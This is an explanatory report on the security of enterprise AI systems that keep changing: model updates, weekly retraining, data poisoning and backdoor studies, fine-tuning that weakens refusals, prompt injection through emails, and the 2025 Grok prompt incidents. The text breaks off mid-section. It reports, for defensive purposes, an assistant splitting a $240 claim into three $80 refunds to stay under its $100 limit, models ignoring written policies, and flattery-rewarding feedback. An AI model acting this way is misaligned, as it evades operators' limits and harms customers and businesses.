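# Securing enterprise AI systems that keep changing: retraining, shifting policies and outside model providers

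## What can change in an enterprise AI system, and who can change it?

An enterprise AI system is a product or internal tool that a company builds around one or more machine-learning models. Up to three kinds of organisation help run one. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a model and offers it to others. An inference host, such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, is a cloud service that runs models, often ones that other companies made, and sells access to them. The deployer is the company that builds the model into its own product or work. All three also rely on other suppliers. The joint government guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) lists data, models, software, hardware and outside services among the components that a company may have to source.

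Before an enterprise AI system goes live, a careful deployer has its security team review what data the system can reach, what actions it can take and how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The findings describe the system on the day of the review, but much of it can change afterwards. Some of the people who can change it work for another company. Others work in customer support and would not think of themselves as changing software.

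### An assistant that issues refunds

An imaginary online retailer has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to $100 without human approval. The retailer rents the assistant's language model from a provider, but runs its own small fraud model to score refund requests. Its data scientists retrain the fraud model every week on recent cases. Support staff write the refund rules on a shared page. Those rules are part of the system's policy, meaning the written or coded rules that steer its behaviour.

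When an email arrives, the retailer's software first chooses the model that will handle it, a step called routing. It then fetches relevant material, such as the order record, the refund rules or a help page. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this retrieval-augmented generation and notes that it lets a company change the information available to a system without retraining the model. The software combines the fetched material and the email with the system prompt, which holds the developers' standing instructions, and sends it all to the model. A safety classifier, a smaller model that can block requests or answers, may check the text going into or out of the model. The model outputs text, which can include a request to use a tool, for example to look up the order or refund $40. The retailer's code carries out that request if the assistant has permission and the fraud model doesn't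 flag it.

The table lists who can change each part of the system. The last column is a judgement, and it assumes that the security team monitors code changes and little else.

| Part | Who can change it | How fast | Would the security team notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model's weights | Provider; the host can also change their numerical precision | Days after a new release, if the name in use is one that moves | Only if someone records the version in use |
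| Fraud model's weights | The retailer's data scientists, and indirectly anyone whose cases enter the training data | Weekly | It might see that a training job ran, but not what the model learned |
| System prompt | The retailer's developers | Minutes | Yes, if the prompt sits with the code |
| Refund rules | Support staff | Minutes | Rarely |
| Safety classifiers | Provider, host or developers, each for their own | At any time | Not when the provider or host makes the change |
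| Retrieved documents and emails | Support staff and customers | With every message | Only from logs of what the model received |
| Routing | Developers; provider, inside its own service | Minutes | Only for the retailer's own routing |
| Tools and permissions | Developers and administrators; provider, for tools it hosts | Hours to days | Probably, since new tools usually need code and credentials |

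### Changes that the provider or host makes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how much each input feature influences the output. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that training adjusts them until the model's predictions closely match the desired results. Customers of a hosted model never see the weights, only a name. That name is either the identifier of a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or an alias, which stays the same while the version behind it can change.

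You can't tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. Google Cloud has listed `gemini-2.5-pro` both as an auto-updated alias and as the stable version the alias points to. Aliases can move quickly. Anthropic typically moves its aliases within a week. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has four entries between 5 May and 6 August for new or updated snapshots behind the alias `chat-latest`, each with a recommendation to use a different model in production.

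Hosts add their own rules for upgrading models. Microsoft lets a customer choose between upgrading as soon as a new default version appears, upgrading when the current version expires, and opting out, in which case the deployment stops working once the model retires. It gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and a customer's security team can look up the version in use at any time. Customers don't get these upgrade options for preview models. Microsoft upgrades all deployments of them itself and advises against using them in production.

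Suppose the retailer calls its model by an alias, and the provider points that alias to a new snapshot. The old snapshot passed every claim above $100 to a person. The new one is better at finishing tasks by itself, and it settles a $240 claim with three refunds of $80, each within the limit. This happens without an attacker or any change to the retailer's code.

A provider or host controls more than the model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into three groups. Model-layer changes affect the weights, for example through quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision. System-layer changes affect the prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing around the model. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. A retailer that tests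 its refund prompt in the chatbot may therefore be testing a different system from the one its code will call. None of the seven providers with both surfaces disclosed which dated snapshot of the model was serving the chatbot.

The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Of the seven hosts they examined, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Moving the assistant to another host for a better price therefore changes the system, even if the model's name stays the same.

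The retailer can be harmed whether the provider loosens or tightens its classifier. If the provider loosens it because it was blocking too many harmless requests, a jailbreak (a prompt that a user writes to get round the restrictions on a model's output) that failed during the security review may now succeed. An abusive reply would then go out under the retailer's name. If the provider tightens it, the classifier may block a customer's description of burns from a faulty kettle, leaving a product-safety complaint unanswered.

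### Changes inside the company

The retailer has more control over its fraud model, but the weekly schedule leaves little time to examine each version. Data poisoning means planting training data to change what a model learns. Google separates direct poisoning, where someone alters the dataset itself, from indirect poisoning, where someone contaminates the sources that feed it. Its example of direct poisoning is an insider who mislabels some images for an abuse-detection model, on purpose or by accident. The retailer is more likely to face indirect poisoning. A group of fraudsters could file hundreds of small claims that staff approve without a close look. Those claims would enter the next training run as examples of honest behaviour, and the new fraud model would pass larger claims that fit the same pattern. A bug in automatic labelling can have much the same effect without an attacker.

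Besides weekly retraining, a company can alter a model in-house by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on data for a particular task. The retailer might fine-tune a language model on its best support agents' replies to get the tone right. The retailer would then have a second set of weights to look after, and the model would also learn any bad habits in those replies.

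The refund rules change more often than either model. Before the holidays, a support manager deletes the line that asks for a photograph of damaged goods because the queue is too long. Human agents would probably still ask for one when a claim looked odd, but the assistant may stop asking on every claim at once. The retailer would then lose the only evidence that a false claimant had to produce. The manager's change was a sensible staffing decision, but no developer or security engineer had a reason to see it.

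Developers' edits to the system prompt have similar effects but are more likely to leave a record. A developer who rewrites the prompt to sound friendlier might drop a sentence telling the model to treat the text of an email as a customer's claim, never as an order. The assistant would still pass every politeness test but would be easier to manipulate.

Developers often change routing to save money. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its model for high-volume work, by 80%. A developer at the retailer could start sending all short emails to Luna that same afternoon. If the security team had tested only the larger model against hostile emails, most of the retailer's traffic would now go to a model the team had never tested.

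Tools and permissions are the parts most like ordinary software, and an ordinary change process is most likely to catch changes to them. Suppose a developer lets the assistant change delivery addresses because customers keep asking for it. Anyone who can manipulate the assistant could then redirect a $900 laptop, and the $100 refund limit would not prevent it. Some permissions are set outside the code. Since 26 May 2026, OpenAI has let administrators manage permissions for the tools it hosts, and lists of allowed models, through an administrative interface. A security team that watches only the code repository would miss a change made there.

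### Text that outsiders write

Every email the assistant handles comes from someone outside the company, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the retailer's instructions. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits it by hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the system acts against its operator's wishes. The attacker in a jailbreak is the system's user, but an injection can also come from someone who has no access to the system and writes something that it will later process.

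If a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line of text in one telling the model to approve the application. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

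The damage an injection can do depends on the assistant's tools. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the retailer, the worst case was a refund of $100 or less until the developer added the address tool. After that, the same hostile email could do far more damage. This is one reason to be wary of reviewing each change by itself. The address tool is harmless if customers' emails contain only honest requests, and the risk from the emails was tolerable while the assistant could do little.

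If the $100 limit is a sentence in the system prompt, a new snapshot, a careless edit or a persuasive email can undo it. If the code that pays refunds enforces the limit, no change to the model or the prompt can raise it, though the three refunds of $80 show that the code must count refunds per order as well as check the size of each. David C favours safeguards like this that do not rely on a language model. He also passes on a stricter rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, the rule would take the refund tool away from the assistant, since no retailer lets customers approve their own refunds. The retailer chose the $100 limit because it expected the savings to outweigh the losses, and it based that judgment on the system as it stood at launch.

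### Why a security review can lapse

A security team can rely on an old review of ordinary software because it can check that the reviewed program is still the one in use. Build records list the exact code and the version of every library. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether even one byte differs. If nothing differs, the program will generally treat the same input in the same way, though researchers may still discover an old flaw in the unchanged program. The usual rule is therefore to review again when the code or its dependencies change.

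That rule would not have caught most of the changes above, partly because a model can change without disturbing the code that calls it. Microsoft distinguishes a model's version from the API version, which sets the format of messages between the code and the model. New weights do not always need a new API version. When they don't, the retailer's software keeps running after the upgrade, and its connection tests still pass.

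Pinning a snapshot, or calling it by its own identifier, removes the problem of the moving alias but leaves others. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier stay fixed, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next token from the model's predictions, can change under the same identifier. It says such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, which may well be true for most uses, but a provider cannot know which minor differences will matter to a refund assistant.

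On 13 March 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the image encoder of GPT-5.4, the component that turns pictures into something the model can process. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI told customers they needed to take no action. A retailer whose assistant judges photographs of broken crockery would still have had good reason to test again. OpenAI published the version and date, so this was not a silent update (a change in behaviour that nobody publicly ties to a named version and date), but the retailer needed someone reading the changelog to learn of it.

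Replicate comes closest to the practice in ordinary software. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so a customer can confirm that the model it is calling is bit-for-bit identical to the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other six hosts or the nine providers in their sample. The retailer still could not learn anything about its refund rules or last week's training run from a hash of the model.

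Even a system that nobody touches can become less reliable. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, warns that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than ordinary software because their input data, or the patterns in those data, drift away from what the systems learned in training. For example, a fraud model trained on last spring's claims gets worse as fraudsters change their methods. The framework adds that developers can struggle to choose the right tests, because the usual controls on ordinary code don't apply to AI in the same way.

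Many companies still review the security of their AI tools only once or not at all. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing that security before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed periodically, 24% reviewed once and roughly a third had no process. The increase is progress, but periodic reviews may still be scheduled by date rather than prompted by changes to the system, and a quarterly review would cover about one in thirteen versions of the retailer's fraud model.

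## What security risks come from retraining a model often?

A retraining cycle begins with collecting data and ends when new weights go into use. At the retailer, the cycle takes a week. A script gathers the latest refund claims, a labelling job marks each one as honest or fraudulent, and a training job fits the fraud model to the enlarged dataset. If the new model reaches a target score on a test, another script releases it. Suppose the retailer also fine-tunes its own language model for the assistant every week, using support agents' best replies and customers' ratings of earlier answers. Either cycle can go wrong at any step, and many of the possible failures don't affect the test score.

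### Feedback, logs and labels

Fraudsters who file small claims to make their pattern look honest are attacking the collection step. The labelling step can also fail. Suppose the retraining job labels a claim as honest if nobody disputes it within 60 days, and an engineer shortens the period to 14 days so that the model can learn from fresher cases. Fraud that takes three weeks to be discovered now enters the training set labelled as honest. The model's own decisions also affect the training set, because a claim that it passes and nobody investigates becomes another honest example, making the next version more likely to pass similar claims.

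Attackers can also manipulate a model through customers' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in experiments that a single user with no special access could change a model's behaviour for everyone by prompting it and voting its answers up or down. Models trained on these votes learned invented facts and false financial news, and became more likely to write insecure code. The attack works only if the developer trains on the votes, but each vote is a legitimate use of the rating button.

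Ratings can also make a model worse when nobody is attacking it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers built models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality in a small study, but an experiment with the signals failed, and the developers concluded that they should not train directly for them. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal rewarded flattery, a problem already known from ChatGPT. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. The developers kept the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

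At the retailer, answers that grant refunds presumably get the best ratings, so an assistant trained to earn good ratings would learn to grant them.

When somebody discovers damage like this, the retailer has to find out which examples caused it and which versions of the model learned from them. This requires data provenance, a record of where each example came from, who or what labelled it and when it entered the training set. The retailer also needs a fixed copy of each week's data, because a database that staff keep correcting can't show what the model learned from in March. These copies are cheap to store, but the bigger drawback is that customers lose some privacy because the retailer keeps their data for longer.

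### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, by poisoning a small number of training documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which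 for a large model means an enormous number of documents.

Few deployers train a language model from scratch, so the team's fine-tuning tests are closer to the retailer's case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the number of clean ones made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

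Later work has found exceptions. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a kind of poisoning that made a model bring up Catholicism. Its strength depended on the percentage of training examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data strengthened the poison. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on 100,000 poisoned examples, it showed the planted behaviour, answering Michael in German, at most 4% of the time. When the poisoned examples were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, about 500 were enough to plant the behaviour, but 400 were not. With so few poisoned examples, adding still more clean data weakened the effect.

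The figure of 250 is not a reliable threshold for a deployer's own data, since it comes from one simple backdoor in models trained from scratch. The more useful lesson is that adding clean data does not reliably weaken a poisoning attack. The fine-tuning tests started at 1,000 clean examples, so they cover the amount of data a retailer might use for its assistant. In a set that small, though, a hundred poisoned examples would be about a tenth of the data, and one person could read the whole set in a few days.

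The attacker also has to get the examples into the training data. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples, and noted that there is less research on how feasible this is for fine-tuning data. A support agent or a contractor who supplies labelled examples could do it, but a customer can write only emails and ratings. All of these experiments used language models, so they are weak evidence about the fraud model, which learns from amounts, dates and account histories.

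### Private data in the training set

Support agents' replies contain names, addresses and order numbers, and a model trained on them may reproduce some of these. Poisoned examples can make the leak worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) put 100 poisoned examples into fine-tuning sets of 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The rate at which an attacker could extract training text almost word for word stayed between 6.0% and 7.5% as the sets grew, so here too more clean data gave little protection. In many configurations, 50 poisoned examples were about as effective.

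Withdrawing the model ends most other failures in the retraining cycle, but after a leak the attacker still has the text. The retailer is therefore better off removing personal details from the replies before training than looking for leaks afterwards. The assistant can still get a customer's address from the order system when it needs it.

### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

Before releasing a chat model, a provider usually trains it to refuse harmful requests. A deployer who fine-tunes the model can undo part of that training, even if the new data contains no harmful examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested it before and after with 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers that received the worst harmfulness score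 rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training with larger steps or smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make newer models less safe. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights did more damage.

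How much refusals weakened depended on the kind of training data. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Medical exam questions never weakened them by as much as 10 points, and maths problems did so in only one model. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss from the same set of maths problems, even in a Llama model where Cao and colleagues found almost none. Narrow training data therefore don't guarantee that refusals will hold. Support replies are probably more like Alpaca than like maths problems, since they answer all sorts of requests helpfully.

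Retraining can change a model's safety by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times with the same model, data and settings, changing only the random seed. Harmful compliance differed between repeats by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For a company that retrains every week, a good result last week is therefore weak evidence about this week's model, even if the data have hardly changed.

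Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might weaken refusals because models forget their safety training or because learning to be helpful conflicts with it. Cao and colleagues tested for forgetting with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the readings for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that point. Fine-tuning seems to preserve the information that a request is harmful but weaken its connection to refusal. The probes cannot establish that the shift causes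 the weaker refusals.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The researchers copied the final-layer activity of a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version and recovered 96.9% of the margin by which refusing words had outscored complying ones. In their account, the model already represents harmful content, and safety training routes that representation to refusals through a few sensitive directions in the last layers. A small update for an unrelated purpose can disturb this connection.

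In one test, training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from 6.2% to 75.4%. The procedure was rough, with five passes over the data and changes to every weight. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so an ordinary quality check would probably have stopped the release. A LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying for a deployer because the resulting model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests but lost only about 3 points on MMLU.

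Harmless training data need special care when they teach a model to answer innocent requests it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that such training can make a model refuse less in general. The retailer might want to collect this kind of data if, say, its assistant kept refusing to discuss burns from a faulty kettle.

General safety tests can also miss the loss of safety that matters most to a business. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, found that 15 of 16 fine-tuned models refused less than their originals. In a separate case study, they fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used a protected attribute such as sex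 or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The assistant was already unsafe for this job, and fine-tuning made it less safe while improving the quality scores of its decisions.

### Repeated fine-tuning, and what the defences cost

A weekly retraining cycle may start each time from the previous week's model. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how three successive rounds of training affect safety. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Some rounds reduced compliance with harmful requests, but both models ended every sequence more compliant than they began. Llama's compliance rate rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%, and ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. After training on the science questions, the rate was 10.4% when they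 came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A dataset that passed a safety check in one round can therefore do much more damage in a later one.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) notes that most earlier defences address only a single round of fine-tuning. The table shows the results and drawbacks of several defences. The studies used different tests, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

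| Defence | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mix refusals into one fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues: with 500 safety examples, 19.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst score after Alpaca, against 31.8% without | The original rate was 5.5%, and 1,000 safety examples did no better |
| Mix 500 safety examples into each of three rounds | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado: Mistral-7B complied with 1.0% of harmful requests, against 69.6% without | Refusals of harmless but alarming requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4% |
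| Train the model to match the original's outputs on those 500 examples | Ruellan and Benavides-Prado: 46.7%, against 69.6% without | Refusals of harmless requests rose only to 18.1%, but most of the original's 52.1% harmful compliance remained |
| Use LoRA instead of training all weights | Guo and colleagues: 2.4% harmful compliance after 100 examples, against 75.4% | The rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples |
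| Repair the model afterwards with a few safety examples | Guo and colleagues: 10 examples brought harmful compliance to 0% after a 100-example fine-tuning | A 5,000-example fine-tuning needed 50, and one reading test fell by 10.6 points in one setting |
| Patch the finished weights | Seth and colleagues: the refusal rate of one badly weakened model rose from 13.6% to 68.0% within seconds | The patch needs two reference models; retraining with a safety constraint reached 89.0% but takes hours |

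A deployer is most likely to overlook the increase in refusals of harmless requests. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, scores on the three trained tasks stayed about the same whichever defence they used. A team that tested only those tasks would not learn that its model now refused two thirds of the harmless requests that sound alarming. For a retailer, those could include complaints about dangerous products.

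Repairing the model after each fine-tuning fits a weekly schedule best because it is so cheap. Guo and colleagues report testing their repaired models on knowledge, reading and science questions, which are a poor measure of over-refusal, so the retailer would have to measure that itself.

### Releasing a version and going back

Nobody can do a full security review of each model 52 times a year. The retailer will either automate most of the checks or start skipping them, probably in a busy week. An automated release gate, a check that a change must pass before it reaches users, can run every time. For the assistant, it should cover harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and cases from the retailer's own business. A company that runs its own model can also use Cao and colleagues' probes as a quick first check. The probes need only one pass through the model per request, without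 generating an answer, and they rank versions of a model fairly well by how far their refusals have weakened.

No gate can test for a trigger that nobody knows about. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples that contained a few trigger words, together with ordinary refusals. On plain harmful requests, 4.2% of its answers got the worst score, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger words added, 63.3% did. For backdoors, then, the retailer has to rely more on controlling who can add training data and on knowing where each example came from. (A model that arrives already tampered with is a separate problem, for the part on suppliers.)

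If a bad version gets through, the retailer needs to roll back to an earlier version. This requires more than the old weights, because the fraud model also depends on the code that prepares its inputs and the threshold above which it flags a claim, and both may have changed since the old version ran. The retailer should store the weights, code and threshold together and practise restoring them. Seth and colleagues built a software library that takes a similar approach. It bundles each model into a versioned package that an operator can roll back, and it releases the package only if it clears set safety thresholds.

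The retailer needs its provenance records to find the latest clean version to restore. If poisoned claims entered the data six weeks before anybody noticed, last week's model learned from them too. Staff must also remove the poisoned claims before the next scheduled retraining, or the flaw will come back within days. The restored model will miss any kind of fraud that only the later versions had learned to recognise, so human reviewers may have to check more claims for a while.

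### How small risks add up over a year

Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the others. With weekly releases, the chance of at least one flawed release in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. If pre-release checks block 80% of flawed releases, the chance that a given release brings a serious flaw to users falls to 0.2%, and the yearly chance falls to about 10%.

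On the same assumption, a company that releases four times a year has only about a 4% chance of a flawed release in a year, even without a gate. But releasing less often doesn't reduce the expected time with a flawed model. If the next version removes the flaw, a flawed quarterly release stays in use for 13 weeks and a flawed weekly one for one week, so the expected time is about half a week per year on both schedules. The weekly schedule is worse mainly for harms that a short exposure can cause, such as a leak of customers' addresses.

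The independence assumption is doubtful because weekly versions share most of their data, the same labelling job and the same gate. In the extreme case, a shared fault affects every release or none. The chance of a fault in a year is then only 1%, but the fault lasts all 52 weeks. The gate may also miss the same kind of flaw every time. A gate that catches every ordinary mistake but no backdoors could still catch 80% of flaws on average, and a backdoor that passed once would keep passing.

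The risk can also change during the year. Successive fine-tunings can add to each other's damage, and an attacker can keep submitting bad data until some gets through. But a team that finds a flaw will usually add a test for it. A company can gradually replace the assumed 1% with its own estimate by counting the releases that the gate stopped and the flaws found later.

### The case for retraining often

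Frequent retraining is most justified for fraud and malware detection, because attackers study these defences and adapt to them. A new trick may keep working until the retailer retrains its fraud model, and other fraudsters can copy it in the meantime. Malware authors likewise alter their programs until detectors stop recognising them. For these models, keeping an old version can easily be riskier than releasing a new one that might have a flaw.

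Retraining can also repair damage, as Guo and colleagues did with ten safety examples. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly and unevenly weakened a planted backdoor. But attackers can also target fast repair. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies attacks on a defence that retrains quickly on newly seen attacks. In its setup, each submitted example becomes about three training examples, which multiplies false reports as well as true ones.

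The retailer's two models don't need the same schedule. Fraudsters may change their methods from one week to the next, so weekly retraining makes sense for the fraud model. What counts as a good reply to a customer hardly changes in a year, so the retailer could fine-tune the assistant twice a year, which would leave enough time for someone to read the training data. Starting each time from the original weights instead of the last version would avoid the damage that builds up over successive rounds.

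## What happens to security when the rules that steer an AI system change?

A rule can change faster than a model because nobody has to collect data or train anything. When the retailer's support manager deletes the line that asks for a photograph of damaged goods, the assistant works without that line from the next email on. As with the $100 refund limit, a lot depends on whether the rule is a sentence in the prompt or a check in the code.

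### Where a company can put a rule

Most rules begin as text in the system prompt, and models often break them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent (a model that acts through tools) serves airline or shop customers under a written policy. An open-weight model with 26 billion parameters broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of the tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, or in 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm. It broke the shop's policy in 30.8% of such calls. Today's best models probably do better, but size alone does not solve the problem, since Llama-3.3-70B broke the airline's policy in 86.9% of such calls.

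A safety classifier works outside the model, so an email that manipulates the model doesn't necessarily get past the classifier. But developers train the classifier on examples, and nobody can tell exactly what it will block by inspecting its weights. Changing it can also take weeks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change that took several weeks, in which the company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier.

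A company can skip the retraining by having a moderation model read the written policy at run time, so that a new rule takes effect as soon as someone saves the document. PolicyGuard turns a policy into checklists and has a language model read the whole dialogue before each call that would change something. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented PolicyGuard to compare it with their own system, it took 74% longer to run than an agent without the check. PolicyGuard's developers also found that quality fell when they replaced the checking model, so a new moderation model can change how the policy is enforced even if the document stays the same.

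Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that a router is a safety policy as well as a way to control cost, because it decides how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets. They want routers to weigh how bad a failure would be as well as how hard the request looks. The retailer's rule of sending short emails to a cheaper model ignores the harm a failure could do, so an email saying "please refund me to my new card" would go to the cheaper model.

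Permissions in code are the strictest constraint, but some rules can't be enforced that way. *ActPlane* (2026), a study of enforcement by the operating system, had to leave out rules that have no effect the operating system can observe. "Be patient with upset customers" is one such rule. Code can enforce part of the photograph rule, because it can check that a customer attached a picture but not that the picture shows a broken cup.

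| Form of the rule | How reliably it binds | How fast it can change | Record of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the system prompt | The model may ignore it, and hostile text may override it | Minutes | Good if the text sits with the code, poor if it sits on a shared page |
| Safety classifier | Blocks what it flags, with misses and false alarms | Days to weeks if it needs retraining | The owner's training records; a customer may see only different refusals |
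| Written policy read by a moderation model | As well as that model applies it | Minutes | The document's history, plus the moderation model's version |
| Routing rule | Exactly, though it may act on a model's poor guess about the request | Minutes | Configuration history and the model name in each response |
| Permission in code | Every call that passes through the check | Hours to days | Code history, reviewer and release date |

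### How altered prompts changed Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers posts on the social network X. In 2025, three changes to its instructions got past xAI's controls, each in a different way.

In February an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. Users found the instruction because they could see the prompt, and xAI then removed it.

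Someone made the second change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, altering the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a specific answer on a political topic. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and conceded that the person had circumvented the code review for prompts, but didn't name them. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

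The third change came less than two months later. Late on 7 July, an xAI update to code upstream of the bot brought deprecated instructions back into use. Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of a post and to keep its reply engaging. Many companies would accept those last two for a social media bot, but when Grok replied to an extremist post, they led it to write more of the same.

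xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the incident was a bug and that nobody had altered the model or its training data. In the letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, Lim said xAI had deleted the instructions and added tests before release. Engadget reports that xAI also restructured the system and published the new prompt. There may be more to the story. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately edited Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line isn't among those xAI blamed, and outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

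Members of Congress also asked xAI which checks it had put in place to fulfil the promise made in May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Even a strict check on prompt edits might have missed the July change, which arrived as a code update. A deployer is safer comparing the full text the model receives before and after every release, regardless of which file changed.

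### How Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

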